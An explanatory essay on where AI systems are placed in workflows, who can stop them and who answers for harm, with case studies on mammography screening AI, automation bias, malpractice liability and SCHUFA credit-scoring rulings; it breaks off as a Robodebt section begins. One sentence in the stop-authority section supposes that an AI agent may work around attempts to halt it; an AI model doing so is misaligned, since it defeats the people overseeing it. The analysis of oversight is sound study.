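# Where AI Is Placed in a Workflow, Who Can Stop It, and Who Answers for the Result

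## Three questions to ask of any deployed AI system

An organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system fits it into work that people already do. A hospital may use AI to help read X-rays, a bank to help process loan applications, and an army to help choose targets. Usually one organisation, the provider, develops the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. Together they decide, on purpose or by default, at which step the system acts, what the people around it still do, and who can stop it. Those choices largely determine who must answer for any harm the system causes.

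Answering for a result can mean accountability or legal liability. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and defend one's part in it, whether to a superior, a regulator, an inquiry or the person harmed. Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment. A minister may have to explain a failed computer system to parliament without owing any compensation, and a company may pay damages without ever explaining what went wrong. The difference matters with automated systems because the person nearest the machine is easy to punish but may be unable to explain what it did.

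### Where the system acts

The standard vocabulary for placing automation comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A navigation app does the first three when it gathers traffic reports, estimates the delay on each road and picks a route, and the driver does the fourth by steering. The step at which a system's output enters the work is its insertion point. The app's insertion point is the decision stage, because the driver sees the route but not the analysis behind it.

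Automation at any stage is also a matter of degree. Engineers had long used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, a little higher it lists the options or narrows them to a few, and at the top it does everything without human input. Splitting the work into stages makes it possible to describe a system that automates almost all of the analysis but takes no action. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that both the levels and the stages treat full autonomy as the goal, when a designer might increase automation and human control together.

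The stage being automated probably affects how well things go. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) draws on several earlier studies to conclude that automating the decision brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three stages. But this is a tendency, and some specialists doubt that models of this kind predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex plants, agree with a fellow researcher that the models may not describe how such operators behave. The four stages are therefore more useful for locating a system in a workflow than for predicting its results, which depend heavily on the people around it.

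### What the person does

Each insertion point has a human function, the task that a person did before or still does. The system may replace the person in that task or amplify the person, who keeps the task and does it faster or better. Translation software replaces the translator if it translates a manual overnight, but amplifies the translator if it suggests terms while they work. In practice, replacement rarely just removes work. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation also changes what people do. Their new job is usually to watch the machine, which people do badly because their attention fades when nothing happens and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when it is wrong.

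Stock phrases describe how closely a person oversees an AI system. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "out of the loop" for systems that run without approval or monitoring, and "in command" for people who set a system's overall purpose and limits. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), Kandikatla and Radeljić match the arrangement to the risk, with approval for a tool that advises doctors, for instance, and supervision for one that looks for financial fraud.

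Writers use "in the loop" inconsistently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to anyone involved in an individual decision, including supervisors whom others would place "on" the loop and people who have no chance of doing any good there. *Redesign your workflow*, an Australian government guide for businesses, sets out the usual distinction in a table, but its worked example uses "human-in-the-loop" for reminder emails that the software sends unaided. The table recommends approval of every output where the business impact is high, and lighter checks as the impact falls and the volume rises, but it has no row for work with both high impact and high volume.

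One can know that a person is in the loop without knowing what that person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, found that policymakers rarely specify this, and they list nine possible roles. A person in a corrective role catches errors and bias, or adjusts a sound general recommendation to an unusual case, such as a patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. A person in a resilience role takes over, or shuts everything down, when the system breaks. A friction role slows the process, and an interface role connects the system with the people who use it. Other roles serve the people affected. A justificatory role supplies reasons, a dignitary role spares people the indignity of being judged by a machine alone, and an accountability role gives the public somebody to hold responsible. The last two are the stand-in role, which shows that the organisation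 has done something, and the "warm body" role, which preserves a human job.

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and some of them conflict. A reviewer whose role is to slow things down will make a poor emergency backstop. An organisation that has never chosen a role for its reviewer cannot tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person plus a machine combines the strengths of both. Their most telling case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering between stations without realising it. The text showing which station had control was too small for them to notice. The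 Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers. Nobody who developed or deployed the technology is known to have faced consequences.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines this as a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed, bought and managed it. The related term "liability sponge" covers anyone who takes the blame in this way, whether or not that protects someone else.

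Elish draws the idea partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission did too in the opening pages of its report, although the report also described systemic problems. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But the plant's managers had known about clogging pipework for weeks and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators, who could override the safety system but had too little information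 to do it well.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that it is fair to hold the person in the loop responsible only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who weighs a program's suggestion against the patient's history, and is free to reject it, may well meet these conditions. The helmsmen of the McCain lacked the information, and a reviewer with a few seconds per case lacks the time.

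### Who can halt it

Power over a single decision is different from power over the whole system. Stop authority is the recognised right to order that a system be halted, and stop capacity is the practical ability to halt it. Different people may hold them. For example, a manager may have the right to suspend a program that only the provider's engineers can switch off, and the engineers may not be allowed to do so without the manager's approval. Neither is much use to someone who cannot tell that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise the need and the control to act on it, and that without these, oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

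Much public discussion of AI concerns the kill switch, a mechanism meant to halt a system quickly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the switch is the smaller part of the problem. Perez, a law professor, breaks a stop into four dimensions:

1. Technical affordances: what can be interrupted, at which point, how fast and with what side effects.
2. Interruption authority: who may order the stop, and over whose objection.
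3. Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify it.
4. Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

A rule can settle one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may press it. Perez tests the scheme on three older technologies, and the comparison shows how much a stop button alone leaves unresolved.

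An escalator has the simplest kind of stop, because the hazard is visible, recognising it takes no training, and anyone present may press the button. Yet in February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, riders walked past a man whose clothing had caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest that being able and allowed to stop a machine helps little if people do not think to do it. Letting anyone stop the machine also makes accountability harder, because it can be impossible to establish afterwards who should have done so.

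Nobody can safely stop a chemical plant that way, because an abrupt halt may release the heat, pressure and reactive material that the running process keeps in check. Engineers therefore design a shutdown sequence in advance. When a sensor reading reaches a set threshold, the trigger, automatic valves shut the plant down in that sequence. People still have to interpret the alarms that come before the threshold. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff mistook high-pressure alarms for a familiar nuisance, and a toxic release killed four workers. Authority is also narrower here than on an escalator. Since a refinery fire at Richmond in 2012, California has let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but it leaves the order to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows the sequence.

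Stopping one train changes what is safe for those behind it, so a warning has to reach other trains on the network. In 1898 the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway sent the guard of a stranded train at least three-quarters of a mile back along the track to lay small explosive charges that would warn the next driver. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Passengers can raise an alarm too. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, and the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This design is sensible, but it can go badly wrong when nobody tells the passengers. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and climbed out onto the track.

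IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so that it can, for example, hold a load in position. The right category depends on the safe state, the condition in which a halted system causes no further harm, which may be quite different from being switched off.

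Perez uses the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, to show how stopping a system differs from making it safe. An oil train was parked on a slope above the town, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and breakers, as railway instructions directed. Everyone involved had the authority to do what they did, but with the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where forty-seven people died.

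Perez's fourth case is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. Several companies may each control one part of an agent, and the agent may work around attempts to halt it.

### One claims system, placed three ways

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers throughout, shows how the three questions are related. An insurer receives 600 home-damage claims an hour and uses an AI system that runs on the provider's servers. It could place the system at any of three points in its workflow.

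| What the system does | What the claims handler does | Who can halt it | Who can fairly answer for a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises photographs, bills and policy terms (analysis) | Reads the summary, opens the file where needed, decides | The handler, by ignoring the summary | The handler, given time to open the file |
| Recommends payment or refusal (decision) | Approves or rejects each recommendation, in the loop | The handler for one claim; the head of claims for the system | The handler, given time and information; otherwise whoever set the pace |
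| Decides, then pays or sends the refusal (decision and action) | Watches the totals, on the loop | The head of claims has the authority; the provider's engineers have the capacity | The insurer for the placement; the provider for defects in the system |

The middle row is the cautious choice only if the insurer employs enough reviewers. Suppose that reviewing a recommendation properly takes two minutes. Then 600 claims an hour require 600 × 2 = 1,200 minutes of reviewing. One reviewer supplies 60 minutes, so the insurer needs 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 full-time reviewers, even if nobody takes a break. If it employs five, either 450 claims an hour join a backlog or each claim gets thirty seconds. In the second case, the records will still show a human approval for every refusal. The insurer hired the reviewers to correct errors, but they have become stand-ins who could easily serve as its moral crumple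 zone.

The insurer could reduce the reviewers' workload by sending them only the refusals. If one claim in ten is a refusal, two reviewers are enough. But nobody would then check the payments, and fraudsters may notice that before the insurer does.

In the bottom row the constraint is time. Supervision can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time to harm,

with both sides running from the first error. Say that a faulty update at 10:00 makes the system refuse valid claims for water damage. No single refusal looks odd, so a handler checking individual cases would probably miss it. The pattern appears only in the totals, which is why Gaube and colleagues want a layer of oversight that follows a system's results in aggregate, besides the people who check single outputs. Suppose that someone notices after 30 minutes, the head of claims takes 15 to decide,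 and the provider's engineers need 5 to carry out the order. That makes 50 minutes. If the refusal letters go out in a batch at 11:00, the insurer has ten minutes to spare. If each letter goes out as soon as the system produces it, the first one does its damage within moments, and no supervisor could have been quick enough.

The insurer can change either side of the inequality. Holding every refusal for a day lengthens the time to harm but delays answers. An automatic rule that suspends refusals when their rate doubles shortens the time to notice and removes the wait for a decision, but it causes some false alarms after a storm, when an insurer should expect unusual numbers.

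The halt also needs planning. Cutting the system off mid-transfer, as a category 0 stop would, could leave payments half made. It might be safer to complete the payments already under way, hold the refusals and pass new claims to staff. By 10:50 the system has also handled about 500 claims since the faulty update. Somebody has to find and reopen the wrongly refused claims while new ones arrive at ten a minute, and the office may no longer have enough people to read them.

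## Breast cancer screening: the same AI at different points in the reading

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on where to place AI, because researchers have tried similar software at several points in the same routine and measured the results. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for breast X-rays, or mammograms, every year or two. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they meet a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In southern Sweden the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, and only difficult cases go to a meeting.

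The second reading takes a lot of work for the few cancers it adds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Even two readers miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one, generally have a worse prognosis, and on review 20–30% of them had highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

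### Four places for the software

A programme can use AI to sort mammograms before anyone reads them. The software gives each scan a risk score, which determines how many people look at it. In the cautious version, the software replaces the second reader on low-scoring scans, so nobody else checks for a cancer that the only reader overlooks. In the less cautious version, the software clears those scans without any human reader. A cancer on a low-scoring scan then goes undetected until the woman notices symptoms or returns for her next screening.

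The software can also replace one of the two readers on every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The margin of error for the increase in cancers found extended down to zero. A radiologist still reads every scan, but no radiologist catches the cancers that only the second reader would have spotted.

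Software that marks suspicious spots while a radiologist reads helps with the search but does not replace the radiologist. Of the four stages of automation, it belongs to analysis. The errors it can hide are harder to identify, because the radiologist still looks at every image but may look less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

Finally, the software can check scans after the radiologists have made their decision, and send any it flags as suspicious back to them. This adds a check that no person did before. Cancers are still missed if neither the radiologists nor the software detects them, or if a radiologist wrongly dismisses the alert. The extra check also saves no reading time, which may be why programmes short of staff prefer sorting.

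### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious spots on them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial system that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but turned on the marks only after looking at the images without them. The 1% of scans rated highest-risk carried a special flag, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

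Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The interval cancers took two more years to emerge, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported them.

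| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did meet its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

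AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other 65 at a later stage, and some may never have harmed anyone. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue) did not become more common. These findings are reassuring, but further rounds of screening are needed to show how many of the additional cancers would have been harmless.

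Lång and colleagues' interim analysis, which covered about 40,000 women screened with AI, gives some idea of the risk of letting software clear low-scoring scans alone. Of the 244 cancers found in that group, 208 had the top score. Single readers found six among the 30,464 scans scored 1 to 7. If the software cleared those scans alone, a programme would avoid roughly two-thirds of its remaining readings but miss those six cancers. It would also no longer have people reading those scans, and they are the most likely to notice if the scores went wrong.

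All the reading took place at one unit, using images from one make of X-ray machine. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and in the trial only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

### The PRAIM study

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, but it is weaker evidence of the AI's effect. Its software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of all scans as normal before anyone read them. When a radiologist judged a scan clear that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the software assisted them without replacing either one.

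The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 alerts the radiologists rejected were for women with cancer.

The radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI, which weakens the comparison. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched back to their usual software for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they liked. The AI group therefore got a disproportionate share of the easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data to make the groups comparable. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the group read without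 AI, and clearly more recalls (44.5 against 38.4). Afterwards, it had 6.7 cancers against 5.7, and slightly fewer recalls (37.4 against 38.3).

The correction reverses one of PRAIM's main results, so that result depends on the correction being right. Other statistical methods gave similar answers, which supports it, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. More than half of the corrected gain also consisted of in situ cancers, some of which might never have become dangerous. Vara, which makes the software, employed some of the authors. PRAIM is more useful as evidence that such software can work with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine. It also shows that users may change where in the workflow they use the AI to suit themselves, whatever the designers intended.

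### When the software is wrong

Average results can hide what happens on the scans where the software is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

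The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of scans when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% for the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the very experienced got more than half of the scans wrong when the AI was wrong. That group had only five people, and a system that erred on 12 of 40 scans would be a poor one to buy. Choosing an exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall someone.

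A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI product in a pilot study published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. On the cancers that the software had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these scans slightly less often and for slightly less time, though the differences seem too small to explain the whole drop. When the software raised a false alarm, readers were better at clearing the scan than they had been unaided. Chen's team concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing misses.

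These results are hard to reconcile with MASAI, where the share of cancers caught went up. Part of the explanation must be that the experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening unit would see. MASAI's readers also often overruled the software. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women whose scans carried the special flag, despite the instruction. But Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if the software gains a reputation for safety.

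Research outside radiology gives reason for caution about pairing people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, as reading a scan does. The screening studies add evidence from whole services, where AI can change who reads a scan as well as what the reader thinks of it. MASAI had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists working with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

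PRAIM comes a little closer, because Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no one had read the scans that the software tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women with such scans, of whom 20 had cancer and 1,885 did not. Without those readings, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher in the main analysis, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,885 unnecessary recalls depends on what a screening programme is for, so a trial cannot settle it.

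### Who gets the blame

A radiologist who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might react. More than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and almost 75% when the AI had found it.

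Telling participants how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, only a third of the participants given this information sided with the patient. Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as magic.

The follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, kept the error and the harm to the patient the same but changed when the radiologist saw the AI result. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already in view, 74.7% found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. This is close to the figure for no AI, so reading the scan first without AI removed most of the added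 blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the second reading helps when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

The participants were online volunteers reading short stories about brain scans. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many countries do not use juries for such cases. German courts, for instance, rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) put a chemotherapy case to 248 German physicians and to the public in both countries. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 6.0 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it at 5.3. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting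 scored about the same. Experts, too, seem to judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's conventional advice than for accepting it.

Radiologists may recall women to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researcher Grayson Baird argues that disagreeing with AI has become too legally risky for radiologists, and that patients undergo needless tests and anxiety as a result. MASAI kept its false alarms down because radiologists felt free to dismiss flagged scans, but each dismissal would look bad in court if the woman later developed cancer.

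Sorting also concentrates responsibility. In MASAI, one radiologist made the decision on more than nine in ten scans, a decision two radiologists would previously have shared. That radiologist did not choose to remove the second reader and did not set the score that determined which scans had only one. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for the software. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

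### Going back to two readers

Stopping the AI on a single scan is easy. In PRAIM, radiologists did so by opening the other viewer. In MASAI, the software failed to score 306 of the first 39,996 scans in the AI group, and those went to ordinary double reading. Double reading is the safe fallback for this kind of AI, and it works well as long as only a few scans need it.

The organisation that runs a screening programme normally decides whether to suspend the AI across it, and needs to know when to do so. In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues expected ordinary reading to find about five cancers per 1,000 women, and decided that the trial could stop if the AI group's rate fell to three. They needed 80,000 women to test for a fall of that size, so they did not have the result until September 2022, 17 months after the trial began. By then the AI group's rate was 6.1, and the trial continued.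 A routine programme would face the same delay and would have no control group for comparison.

Interval cancers are the best evidence of missed disease, but they take about two years to collect. Other signals arrive sooner but are less informative. MASAI tracked the overall recall rate, since a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers. In PRAIM, the vendor monitored the software's predictions live, which could reveal a sudden change in the scores but not whether a particular low score was wrong. The provider may therefore notice a fault before the deployer, who has the authority to act on it.

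By that time the software has usually changed. PRAIM's went through ten updates in under 20 months, three of which changed the AI models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that an older version of one product gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a rule that sends scans scoring 10 to two readers no longer selects the same scans. MASAI's researchers are keeping their mammograms to test later versions on them.

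A prompt decision to stop using the AI helps only if there are enough radiologists to do the extra reading. On MASAI's figures, a unit that gives up the AI needs 79% more readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 970 extra hours for 53,000 women, or six months' work for one radiologist. MASAI's unit could have managed that easily, because it had 16 radiologists still double-reading the other half of the women. A programme that has moved all its scans to AI has no such reserve unless it pays for extra radiologists.

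Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and Lång calls the bar for starting "rather low" because it mostly involves connecting software to existing systems. Stopping could become much harder if programmes leave posts empty because of the hours saved. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, expects radiologists to move to other clinical work and shorten waiting times there. They could still return to screening in an emergency, but that would take them away from those other patients. New readers may also be harder to train, because under MASAI's experience rule a beginner in a fully AI-supported programme could read only the 7% or so of scans with the top score.

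A unit short of readers could restore the second reading for only some scans. In the interim analysis, 30 of the 36 cancers that single readers found were among the 6,351 scans scored 8 or 9. Reading those twice would take about 6,000 extra readings, compared with 37,000 for a full return to double reading. Doing so would make sense if the single readers were missing too many cancers. If the scores were faulty, the unit could not use them to choose which scans to read twice, and it would have to find the extra readers or screen fewer women.

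## Credit scores and welfare debts: when the automated step is the decision

Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the mammogram when in doubt about the screening software, a loan officer who doubts a credit score cannot check how it was calculated, because another company produced it and keeps the formula secret. The officer may still sign the refusal, but the score may already have determined the outcome. European courts have spent several years working out who must answer for such a refusal.

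### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely a person is to pay. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did. In the case that reached the European Union's highest court, the CJEU (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

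The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to contest the result and have a human intervene.

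The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. It assessed the effect on OQ using the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

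The ruling puts the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, which knows how it was calculated. Under a narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no such duty. The bank might have had it, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA reaches a score, so each company could have referred the applicant to the other.

It also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) pointed out that the result rests on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score, produced by the same software, could be a decision when one lender uses it and only information when another does.

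It is hard to prove how much a lending decision depended on a credit score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 applicants score below a bank's usual threshold and its loan officers refuse 194 of them. If the officers would have refused 150 of those 194 anyway because the applicants' incomes were too low, the score changed at most 44 outcomes, even though it seems to have decided nearly all of them. An applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot tell whether the score caused it.

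### Who has to prove it

German courts soon disagreed about how much an applicant must show, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. In 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, given SCHUFA's place in the credit market, and left the company to prove otherwise. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. The court in Leipzig had gone further in 2024, requiring only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required concrete evidence about the particular refusal, which claimants regularly failed to produce.

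Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely settled the question of proof on 21 October 2026. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the court's rule the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows at once, courts are to presume that the score caused the refusal, so the applicant no longer needs to know what happened inside the bank. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges named six appeal courts that had set too strict a standard, and they also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim to trade secrecy.

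SCHUFA nevertheless presented the result as a victory. The court overturned rulings from Dresden that would have made the company disclose its weighting almost routinely, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that Dresden must now rehear the four cases. People can demand the fuller explanation only after a score has harmed them, for example by losing them a loan or a flat. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. The objection is strong, because a person who learned earlier how SCHUFA weighed each item might correct a damaging error before applying for anything.

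Even a successful claimant may wait years. OQ complained in October 2018, and the Wiesbaden court gave its final ruling in late 2025. The ruling requires SCHUFA to give an individual explanation of OQ's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The regulator must also act against SCHUFA but may choose how, according to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

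A useful explanation would have to be quite detailed. In a related Austrian case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, a court-appointed expert listed what the agency should provide. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the list includes the personal data used, how the model turned them into a score, and the value of each factor for the person concerned. The expert also wanted a list of other consumers scored under the same rules, presumably so the claimant could check that the agency had applied them consistently.

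Regulators have found cases easier to decide when nobody reviewed the refusal. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier and received a confirmation, then a rejection about a minute later. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), took up the complaint against both the supplier and the credit agency KSV1870. It found no human involvement in the rejection and held that each company had made an automated decision. The supplier's decision was permissible because it was necessary for entering into a contract, but the authority reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. KSV1870's decision was unlawful because the agency had no contract with the applicant, no consent and no law to rely on. In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for sending boilerplate answers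 to people whose card applications it had automatically rejected.

The Austrian order covers only the person who complained. It bars KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions about them without their consent. The agency can go on scoring everyone else until another complaint, a court or a change of law stops it.

Germany has authorised scoring by statute. A new section 37a of its data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026 and is meant to supply the legal basis that Article 22 requires. The industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim but said that the draft failed to provide legal certainty, and it objected to an outright ban on using address data. PayTechLaw advises banks that want to stay outside Article 22 to show that the score plays only a supporting role, if necessary by documenting human involvement. A bank could follow that advice by giving its loan officers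 real discretion or by having them approve the score as a formality.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government ran the automated step, and the result was a demand for money. The scheme applied a simple rule that anyone could have worked out on paper, with no machine learning. It is still relevant to AI because the harm came from where the government placed the rule, which checks the government removed, and who declined to stop the scheme.

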